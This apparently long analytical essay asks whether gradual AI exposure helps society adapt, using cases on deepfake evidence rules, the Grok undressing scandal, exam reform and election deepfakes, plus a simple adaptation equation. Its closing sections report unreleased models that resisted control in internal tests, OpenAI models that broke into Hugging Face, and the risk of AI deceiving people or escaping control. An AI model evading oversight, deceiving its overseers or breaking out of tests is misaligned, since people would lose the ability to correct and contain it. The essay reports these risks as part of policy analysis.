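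One of the first known attempts to pass off a deepfake as genuine evidence came in a California housing dispute, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, when the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and a twitch every few seconds, according to a news report reproduced in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that she ended the case as a penalty on 9 September 2025. She also suspected many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and technical expertise to investigate them all, according to Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026).

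The committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts has been debating AI since 2023 and has two proposals. Rule 707 covers output that a party openly presents as the work of AI, such as a facial-recognition match. If no expert testifies about the output, the party would have to show that the output meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. Rule 901(c) covers deepfakes. At present, a party need only offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is genuine. Under the draft, if an opponent presents enough evidence to support a finding that AI fabricated the item, the party offering it would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not genuine.

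Neither rule is close to taking effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised Rule 707 in May and decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said it could not take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. It also describes the committee as apparently split over deepfakes. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

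The committee is waiting on deepfakes mainly because courts have seen so few. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research body, surveyed federal judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it only once.

But the survey asked about challenges, so it could not count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge pointed the researchers to a case in which a grand jury indicted an innocent person because an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the details came out only when a court sentenced the informant. Erica Yew, a California judge, believes that fake or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and knows of no central place where courts can record it. An institution that waits for known cases before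 changing its rules may therefore respond more slowly when fakes are convincing.

The committee has tried to reduce the risk of waiting by keeping a draft of Rule 901(c) ready. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes the draft as a provision for rapid use if problems arise. Supporters of delay want this kind of advance planning, and the committee began it before Mendones. But a finished draft saves only the drafting time. According to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, a rule must still pass the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

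Some lawyers think courts need no new rule because jurors will adapt as they are exposed to deepfakes. Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay the agenda book reproduces, argues that if deepfakes become common, jurors will trust video less and rely on the witness who presents it. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, replied that jurors would be fooled for a long time first, and that a general loss of trust would affect real videos as well as fake ones. In signal detection terms, Cheng expects jurors to move their cut-off, and the reporter objects that this would not increase their discernment.

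Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well untrained people can tell real photographs from AI-made ones. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators recreated it from the description. Each of 136 people then judged ten real pictures and ten AI-made ones.

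Excluding answers marked "unsure", people were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 65.4% of the fakes and wrongly called 35.8% of the real photographs fake, which gives a d′ of about 0.76 with almost no bias toward answering "real" or "fake". They called 51.3% of real receipts fake. Accuracy was 63.2% on the first five pictures and 64.2% on the last five, so people learned little or nothing as they went.

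The generator mattered more than the type of picture. People caught 93% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues call the second figure indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too pessimistic. People called only 35.8% of real photographs fake, so they could still tell Gemini's fakes from real pictures slightly better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.33. Jurors would have more to go on than the participants, who could not zoom in and heard no witnesses. But a dishonest litigant could submit the best of many attempts, which the researchers did not do.

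Software cannot yet reliably detect AI-generated fakes. Four leading AI models caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes made with Gemini, though they never mistook a real photograph for a fake. Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo co-directs a Canadian project to build a free detection tool for courts, and she has tried the tool twice on real material. Both times, its algorithms gave results that conflicted too much to be useful, according to Global News' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’*.

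The first step of Rule 901(c) stops a guilty party from dismissing real evidence just by calling it a deepfake (the "liar's dividend"), but it also requires an honest opponent to produce evidence of fabrication. In 2026 that may mean paying an expert to examine the phone that supposedly took the picture. The rule's scope would remain useful as the technology changes, because it covers images, video, audio and text without relying on any particular flaw in them.

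Louisiana's legislature acted before Mendones, and it too addressed a class of harm. A law signed in June 2025 and in force from 1 August requires attorneys to use "reasonable diligence" to verify evidence before offering it, according to Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom*. But the duty does not cover people who represent themselves.

Courts can also change their practices without changing a rule. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* mentions bench cards, short guides that help judges assess suspicious evidence. Canada's judicial council has issued guidance on both deepfakes and false claims that evidence is deepfaked. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* argues that training judges to apply existing doctrine is the best response for now. If so, the table understates how prepared the federal courts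 are, because it counts only new rules.

### Intimate images and the Grok scandal

People learned of the danger of deepfake pornography from the harm to its first victims, with no separate warning. In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Virginia extended its criminal law to such images in 2019. Congress passed no comparable law until the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

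It took a specific case, as well as years of steady exposure, to produce this law. In October 2023 a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. Her family took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill the following June. A victim legislators could meet seems to have moved them more than many anonymous victims had over the years.

The act's first large test came before it was fully in force. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Congress had given platforms a year to set up removal systems, so American victims could not use the 48-hour rule until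 May 2026. The act's definition of an intimate image covers images made with any software but requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it excluded much of what Grok produced, such as photographs altered to show women in bikinis.

Governments that already had the power to act did so within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under a 2023 law. In June 2025 the British Parliament had made it an offence to create such images, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. The US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue. It had also passed the bill in 2024, but the House let it lapse.

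These responses fit Elmore's view that a shock helps people who have already worked out what to do. The British offence depended on both the planning and the scandal. X also restricted what Grok could do with pictures of real people, which may have prevented more harm than any of the legal steps. That restriction changed the AI system itself, so it was not societal adaptation.

### From AI detectors to supervised exams

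Education is the best case for learning by steady exposure. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Within weeks teachers were marking essays it had written, and they met the problem again every term.

Universities first tried to detect AI-written work. In April 2023 Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI detector. Vanderbilt University switched it off that August. Vanderbilt calculated that, at Turnitin's stated false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted in 2022. Human markers were unreliable too, missing 94% of the AI-written exam answers that researchers at the University of Reading submitted under the names of 33 invented students.

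Meanwhile, the share of undergraduates who told Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute that they had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. When nearly all students use AI and markers can't reliably detect it, a rule against it mostly punishes those who happen to get caught.

Some universities have therefore stopped trying to recognise AI text. The University of Sydney announced in November 2024 that it would divide assessment into two kinds. In supervised assessments, such as exams and oral tests, staff decide what help students may use. In the other kind, students may use AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets US students use for handwritten exams, had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and by 80% over two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Oral exams take more staff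 time, but AI can reduce it. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University used an AI voice agent to examine 36 students for about $15 in total.

Supervising an exam, like calling back to confirm a payment, works without anyone having to spot the fake. It addresses a class of harm, including essays bought from a person, and a better chatbot does not weaken it, although hidden earpieces and smart glasses might. Experience probably caused this change. Universities tried detection, saw it fail and moved on within about two years, which was easier because each could change its own rules. However, the lesson they learned was to use supervised exams, which they had run for generations. A university warned in 2020 could have done the same, but few would have paid for it before AI-written essays arrived.

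### Elections that deepfakes did not upset

In elections, warnings about deepfakes came well before the harm. In 2018 BuzzFeed published a fake video of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, to warn people about the technology. In 2019 Texas banned deceptive deepfake videos close to elections. The harm came in January 2024, when automated phone calls in a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The Texas law would not have covered these calls even in Texas, because it applied only to video. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an older and broader law, a 1991 act on automated calls, already covered AI voices.

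Taiwan used both a law and public warnings against deepfakes. Audrey Tang, then its digital minister, has described filming herself being deepfaked in 2022 to show how easy it was. In 2023 the legislature gave candidates a way to have deepfakes of themselves taken down. On election day in January 2024, according to Microsoft, a group linked to China posted fake audio in which the businessman Terry Gou seemed to endorse another candidate, and YouTube quickly removed it. The election went ahead without serious disruption, and Tang credits the early warnings.

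Tang's film was a form of psychological inoculation. But other countries' elections also escaped harm from AI-made content, without any comparable campaign. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no sign that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around that year's major elections.

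Three other explanations fit both Taiwan and the countries that had no such campaign. The first is that people made little use of deceptive AI. The second is that political persuasion is weak whoever produces it. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in the United States, and their best estimate was that contact had zero average effect on whom people vote for in general elections. The third is that most voters' loyalties are fixed, so they accept or reject a recording depending on whom it hurts, as many of the Sudanese commenters did.

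These explanations predict different things. If inoculation protected voters, warned populations should resist a given fake better than unwarned ones, and the effect should fade without reminders. If there was little disruption because deepfakes were little used, disruption should grow with use. If deepfakes are weak at persuading people, even heavy use would move few votes. If fixed party loyalties matter most, deepfakes should do more damage in primaries and referendums, where voters cannot just follow their party.

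Since the midterms of November 2026, little use of AI can no longer explain a calm election in the United States. By one count, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, Nieman Lab, November 2026, citing Poynter). However, the total includes ads that deceived nobody and doesn't measure any effect on votes, so it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

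Rules on political deepfakes are also weak. The law firm Phelps Dunbar describes a Louisiana law with fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation, which a well-funded campaign could treat as a small expense. Free-speech law limits how much further American legislators can go. In Open to Debate's November 2026 debate *Should AI Deepfakes Be Treated as Protected Political Speech?*, one side argued that the country can inform voters without banning deepfakes, and the other argued that automatic protection would distort the rights the First Amendment protects.

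Rules written in advance can also address the wrong danger. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued in August 2026 that the European Union's AI Act, which has led Anthropic to watermark its models' text, targets a threat that "never really materialized". He expects the burden to fall mainly on people who use AI properly. Regulators who wait for harm at least know what form it takes, though the Texas law shows that a narrow rule can miss even the harm legislators expected.

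### No society went unexposed

These histories can't show what would have happened without exposure, because there is no unexposed society to compare them with. ChatGPT reached most countries within months, and news of each scandal reached nearly all of them. A university that changes its exams after two years of AI essays may be responding to the essays, but also to expert warnings, falling detector accuracy and other universities' decisions over the same period. A society that heard only warnings might have changed its exams later or not at all.

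Comparing places and sectors that AI reached at different times offers a partial substitute. Voice cloning works well in English before it works in languages with little recorded speech. Researchers could record when banks in each country began requiring call-backs, when good clones in the local language appeared and when the first losses followed. If banks in countries where good clones came late adopted the rule before any local loss, they would have learned from losses elsewhere. Researchers could also use the release of OpenAI's Sora app, which opened first in the United States and Canada, to compare how well people there and elsewhere recognised new AI videos in the following months. Sora clips soon spread on other platforms, however, which would weaken the comparison.

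Insurers and courts can already be compared. An article in the agenda book reports that the British loss adjuster McLarens saw suspected fake documents in its claims rise by 300% in the first quarter of 2023, more than two years before Mendones. Not all of those documents necessarily involved AI. Still, American courts could draw on the insurers' experience, and the federal committee used the time to write a rule it has not adopted. Comparing states would give a more precise test. Louisiana attorneys have had a duty to verify evidence since August 2025, and researchers could compare how often fakes get past them with the rate in similar states without that duty, provided that someone audits a random sample of exhibits in both.

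Such comparisons could show that a society can prepare for a harm without suffering it first, but not that it would prepare if nobody anywhere had suffered it. A bank that prepares before the harm reaches its country has still learned from victims elsewhere.

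## Whether a long delay followed by sudden release removes the adaptation

No country has gone without AI for ten years and then received a decade of progress in one day, so nobody can observe what such a release would do. A simple equation can still show which assumptions make a long delay dangerous. The one below is only an illustration and uses invented numbers.

### An equation for catching up

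Let C be the strongest AI capability that the public can use, and let R be the level of capability that society has adapted to, on the same scale. The gap, C − R, is capability that people have no protection against yet. Suppose that adaptation always closes the gap at the same proportional rate, k:

dR/dt = k(C − R)

The left-hand side is the speed at which R rises. If k is 1 per year and capability stays constant, the gap shrinks by about 63% in one year and 95% in three. Now suppose a society has fully adapted to the AI it already has, and capability then rises by 10 units, either all at once or at a steady pace.

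| Release | Largest gap | Gap added up over time | Squared gap added up over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Spread over one year | 6.3 | 10 | 37 |
| Spread over ten years | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The gap added up over time is 10 in every row. At every moment, the gap equals the speed of adaptation divided by k, so the total gap equals the total adaptation, 10 units, divided by k. A sudden release opens a wide gap that soon narrows, while a ten-year rise keeps a gap of about one unit open for a decade. If harm is proportional to the gap, gradual release spreads the harm out without reducing it.

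Gradual release does better only when wide gaps cause disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of the gap, a gap of 10 units causes 100 times as much harm per year as a gap of 1. For a steady rise over T years, total harm is then 100(T − 1 + e^−T)/T². A one-year rise avoids only about a quarter of the harm of a sudden release, because society has little time to adapt during the rise. To avoid much more, gradual release has to be slow compared with adaptation.

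If harm grows more slowly than the gap, sudden release causes less total harm than a gradual rise. For example, if harm grows with the square root of the gap, the total is 6.3 for a sudden release and 11.4 for a ten-year rise. Fraud could work like this if a fairly good voice clone already lets scammers take all of a victim's savings, so a perfect one gets them nothing more.

Losses from voice-cloning scams are probably close to proportional to the number of unprotected families. If so, gradual release would not by itself lower the total losses. Attacks on computer systems are more likely to cause disproportionate harm when many happen at once, because a hospital whose computers fail can send its patients to the next hospital only if that one is still working.

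### Using the delay

Supporters of delay propose preparing defences before release, which the sudden-release case so far leaves out. Suppose defences already cover a share p of the jump on the day of release. The squared harm then falls from 50 to 50(1 − p)². Covering 14% of the jump brings it down to 37, the same as a one-year rise, and covering 58% brings it down to 9, the same as a ten-year rise. If harm is proportional to the gap rather than to its square, any preparation makes a sudden release less harmful than an unprepared gradual one.

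Defenders with early access to a hidden capability might not need long to prepare. If they could adapt to it as fast as an exposed society adapts to a public one, they would cover 14% of the jump in about two months and 58% in about ten. That would be hard to achieve. Nearly seven months after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects, and families who get no warning don't prepare at all. Banks can also prepare while releases continue, so a fair comparison would count some preparation under gradual release too.

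Longer delays need more preparation. Suppose that developers' internal capability rises by one unit a year while the public gets nothing new. Releasing everything after D years, with no preparation, causes D²/2 units of squared harm. A one-year delay causes 0.5 units, compared with 0.37 if the developers released each improvement as it came. A ten-year delay causes 50, compared with 9. Because doubling the delay quadruples the harm, a delay of a few months loses little adaptation, but one of many years loses a lot.

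Supporters of gradual release can also make a stronger claim, that practice raises k. A country that has dealt with several AI scandals may have investigators, lawyers and draft laws ready for the next one. If an unpractised society adapts only half as fast, with k at 0.5, a sudden release produces a total gap of 20 instead of 10, and squared harm of 100 instead of 50. Gradual release then does less harm even if harm is only proportional to the gap. If harm grows with the square of the gap, defences would have to cover 70% of the jump, rather than 58%, for a sudden release to match the ten-year rise.

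If practice raises k, the time between a new AI harm and a rule against it should shrink from one harm to the next. The record so far shows no such trend. American regulators acted within weeks on cloned voices in automated calls, but only because an old law already covered them. Federal courts still have no rule on deepfaked evidence. Habituation, by contrast, would lower k.

### Adaptation that takes five to ten years

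A society that closes 95% of the gap in three years would be adapting fast. One rough estimate from 2023 is that an economy needs 5 to 10 years to absorb a system like ChatGPT, because students spend three to six years at university, employees change jobs every five to ten years, and big government projects take two to ten. This estimate is an intuition, and it concerns jobs and prices more than fraud, but some rules against AI harms have taken about as long. Congress took more than seven years to pass a law on deepfake pornography.

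The next table shows how much the speed of adaptation matters. Each figure is the squared harm from a steady rise as a percentage of the harm from a sudden release in the same society.

| Time to close 95% of the gap | Rise over one year | Rise over two years | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (k = 1) | 74% | 57% | 18% |
| 5 years (k = 0.6) | 83% | 70% | 28% |
| 10 years (k = 0.3) | 91% | 83% | 46% |

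If adaptation takes 5 to 10 years, spreading a rise over one or two years avoids only 9% to 30% of the harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That gap was long enough for a finance department to adapt, since it can adopt a call-back rule in an afternoon, but too short to make much difference to a legislature.

Capability has also kept rising, whereas the table assumes that it stops after 10 units. If public capability rises by one unit a year indefinitely and k is 0.3, the gap settles at about 3.3 units instead of closing. No release schedule can fix that unless it also slows the average rise. The 2023 estimate was part of an argument for slowing AI development.

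One objection is that people don't have to adapt to every system in turn. A company that ignored GPT-3 could start with GPT-4, much as countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones. A society that waits might adapt once, to the final system, and save the effort of adapting to earlier ones. Vanderbilt University wasted effort of this kind on its AI detector. The equation leaves out such waste because it counts all adaptation to early systems in full towards later ones. That is roughly right for a call-back rule, but less so for skill at recognising AI text, which does not always carry over to a new kind of model.

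The equation also leaves out forgetting. Suppose society loses a quarter of its adaptation each year and k is 1. After a rise of 10 units, the gap shrinks to 2 units and stays there, causing harm whether the release was gradual or sudden. Preparation made early in a long delay also fades.

### Released at once, used slowly

The equation assumes that harm begins as soon as the public can use a capability. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is often wrong. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity, it is transformative but slow to spread. They describe three stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organisations only gradually change how they work.

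They give two main examples. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. The second example is now old, and AI has changed some occupations faster than others. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt.

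Slow adoption after a sudden release can reduce harm almost as much as gradual release does. If a developer releases all 10 units at once, but use takes ten years to reach 95% of its eventual level, the squared harm is about 11.5 with k at 1. It would be 50 if everyone used all the units immediately, and 9 if the developer released them gradually over ten years. For harms that come from ordinary firms using AI, such as job losses, the choice between sudden and gradual release may therefore matter less than it seems.

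When people deliberately misuse AI, the limits on how fast organisations can adopt it mostly slow the defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A scammer can use a better voice cloner the evening it comes out, while a bank takes months to change its procedures.

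Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on what society does to prepare. They point out that programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders made good use of them even though anyone could download them. But they also describe a period in the early days of the internet when the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders recovered through better patching, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. This episode fits the equation well, because a wide gap closed after a lot of damage.

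Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. They would use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals, power grids and other weak targets. They worry that governments will restrict companies without strengthening these defences, since restrictions need only the executive branch, while stronger defences need legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They write that if a cheaper training method then puts the restricted capability within everyone's reach, the damage will be "that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". This is the case of sudden release with p close to zero.

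Trying to adapt very quickly can also do damage. In *AI #195*, the AI commentator Zvi noted another rise in cyber incidents in November 2026. The official explanations were mostly that AI had overloaded a system or that an urgent patch had crashed it. His tone suggests he doubts some of these explanations. If they are true, a higher k has a downside that the equation leaves out.

Narayanan said in July that the framework behind the speed-limit argument holds unless and until something breaks with past patterns, such as AI that improves its own successors. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

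### Floods larger than any before

Natural disasters offer evidence on whether experience of moderate harm prepares people for a much larger shock. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. Both events in a pair struck the same place, on average 16 years apart. Experts rated how much the severity, the damage and people's vulnerability changed from the first event to the second.

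People usually learned from the first event. Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs, and management of the risk improved in 71%. But in seven pairs the second event was much more severe than the first, and probably worse than anything local people had experienced. Damage grew in six of those seven and stayed about the same in the other, even though management had generally improved. In the 11 pairs where the second event was only slightly more severe, damage grew in five, stayed about the same in four and fell in two.

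In Malmö, Sweden, a rainstorm of a severity expected about once in 24 years did €6 million of damage. A few years later, in 2014, a storm expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers, flooded basements and did about €66 million of damage. Cape Town added a new dam and rules for saving water after a two-year drought in 2003–2004, but the drought that began in 2015 lasted four years and almost emptied the city's water reserves.

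Kreibich and colleagues give two reasons for such failures. A levee, sewer or reservoir works up to the level it was built for and then stops helping. People also tend to build defences after a disaster and size them for the one they remember. Levees can increase the eventual damage, because they encourage people to settle on the land behind them. Lain's phishing training may have had a similar effect on a small scale by reassuring employees.

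Only two places had less damage from a second event that was more severe than the first. Barcelona spent about €136 million on drainage and other works after a flood in 1995, and damage fell from €33.6 million then to €3.5 million in 2018. Along the Danube in Germany and Austria, the peak flow at one gauge rose from 7,700 cubic metres a second in 2002 to 10,100 in 2013, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Governments there spent about €3.6 billion between the two floods, and far more people received warnings in the second. Barcelona had 23 years between events and the Danube region had 11, and both also reorganised their emergency services in that time, which might raise k and not just R.

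These results lend some support to small steps, because experience helped much more reliably when the next event was of a similar size. They are weaker evidence about delay, because every place in the study had already suffered a first event. Nobody knows whether Malmö would have coped worse in 2014 without the earlier storm. The sample is also small, and a much heavier storm would probably do more damage even in a city that had learned a lot.

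A society that has learned only to look for flaws in fakes could do well through several small releases and then fail at a large one, as a levee holds back small floods but not a large one. Calling back on a known number does not have this weakness. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions another defence that does not have it, the new circuit breakers that regulators introduced after a sudden market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too fast.

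### The systems that companies kept inside in late 2026

Whether to hold back powerful AI indefinitely became a practical question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that researchers had not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all. Another option under discussion was limited access through products for businesses, scientists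 and mathematicians.

A gap can also open without anyone holding a model back for safety. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described Model 2 as an exploratory model that Anthropic was using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and said it routinely trains versions it doesn't intend to release. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though this was a smaller improvement than the earlier jump to Mythos.

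None of these reports measures the gap, so the equation can't include a figure for it. This matters little for short delays. If k is 1 and a developer holds back improvements for three months, releasing them steadily over that time would have caused only about 8% less squared harm. Keeping models internal for years would be different. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that society could then be less prepared for a later jump, and no single company could promise that the jump would never come.

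The public learned what the models could do before they were released. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Politicians responded within hours or days to the fears of staff at the two companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wanted the employees to speak directly to the public, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. This counts against Altman's view that people ignore AI they cannot use. But alarm in Congress adds to R only if it leads to defences, and families learn nothing about cloned voices from news of a mathematical proof.

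The equation counts only harm from AI that the public can use, but models can also do harm before release. In reply to the report, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, and one researcher told Mills that systems smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", a danger that begins inside the company. For such harms, the relevant gap is between internal capability and society's adaptation, and it can widen without a release if internal capability keeps rising while the public version stays the same.

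This doesn't mean the companies should release the models. Public use would not obviously teach anyone how to stop an AI from escaping its tests, and it would add the risk of misuse. Slowing the growth of internal capability would narrow both gaps. Anthropic said it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to strengthen security. Several employees feared executives would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

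### Which harms fit the equation

Fraud fits fairly well because it consists of many separate losses, most of which victims and banks survive, and banks can change their rules while it goes on. Total losses are probably close to proportional to the gap, so the speed of release matters less than whether banks and families prepare. Attacks on software also fit if C stands for what attackers can use, which rises faster than what ordinary firms use.

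Sexual deepfakes fit this model badly, because the harm to the people in them depends only on C and does not fall as the public gets used to the technology. In a society where public capability rises steadily over ten years, it averages 5 units, which adds up to 50 unit-years of harm. A society that delays and then releases everything suddenly in the tenth year avoids that harm. After the tenth year the two societies suffer equally, unless one of them has found a way to block such images.

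The equation fails in another way for the liar's dividend, because this harm can grow as people learn how good AI has become. Part of the adaptation causes the harm, so a rise in R is not entirely good.

The equation is least useful for a first event from which society could not recover, such as a global catastrophe caused by AI, though it seems at first to apply. Suppose that each unit of gap carries a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. The total gap is 10 for both a sudden release and a ten-year rise, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is the same for both, 1 − e^−0.1, or about 9.5%. If the danger instead grows with the square of the gap, at 0.1% a year for each squared unit, the chance is about 4.9% for the sudden release and 0.9% for the ten-year rise, which looks like a strong argument for gradual release.

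But the calculation assumes that people learn how to prevent the catastrophe by living with weaker systems. They may learn nothing from years of cloned voices and fake pictures about an AI that can escape human control, just as Malmö did not learn from the first storm how to drain the second. R would then stay at zero for this danger while C rose, and society would face the same 10-unit gap after ten years of practice as after a sudden release. Learning from the catastrophe itself would not help, because nobody would be in a position to use the lesson. Time before the release would help only if people used it to find a defence without having seen the harm, or to decide not to build the system.
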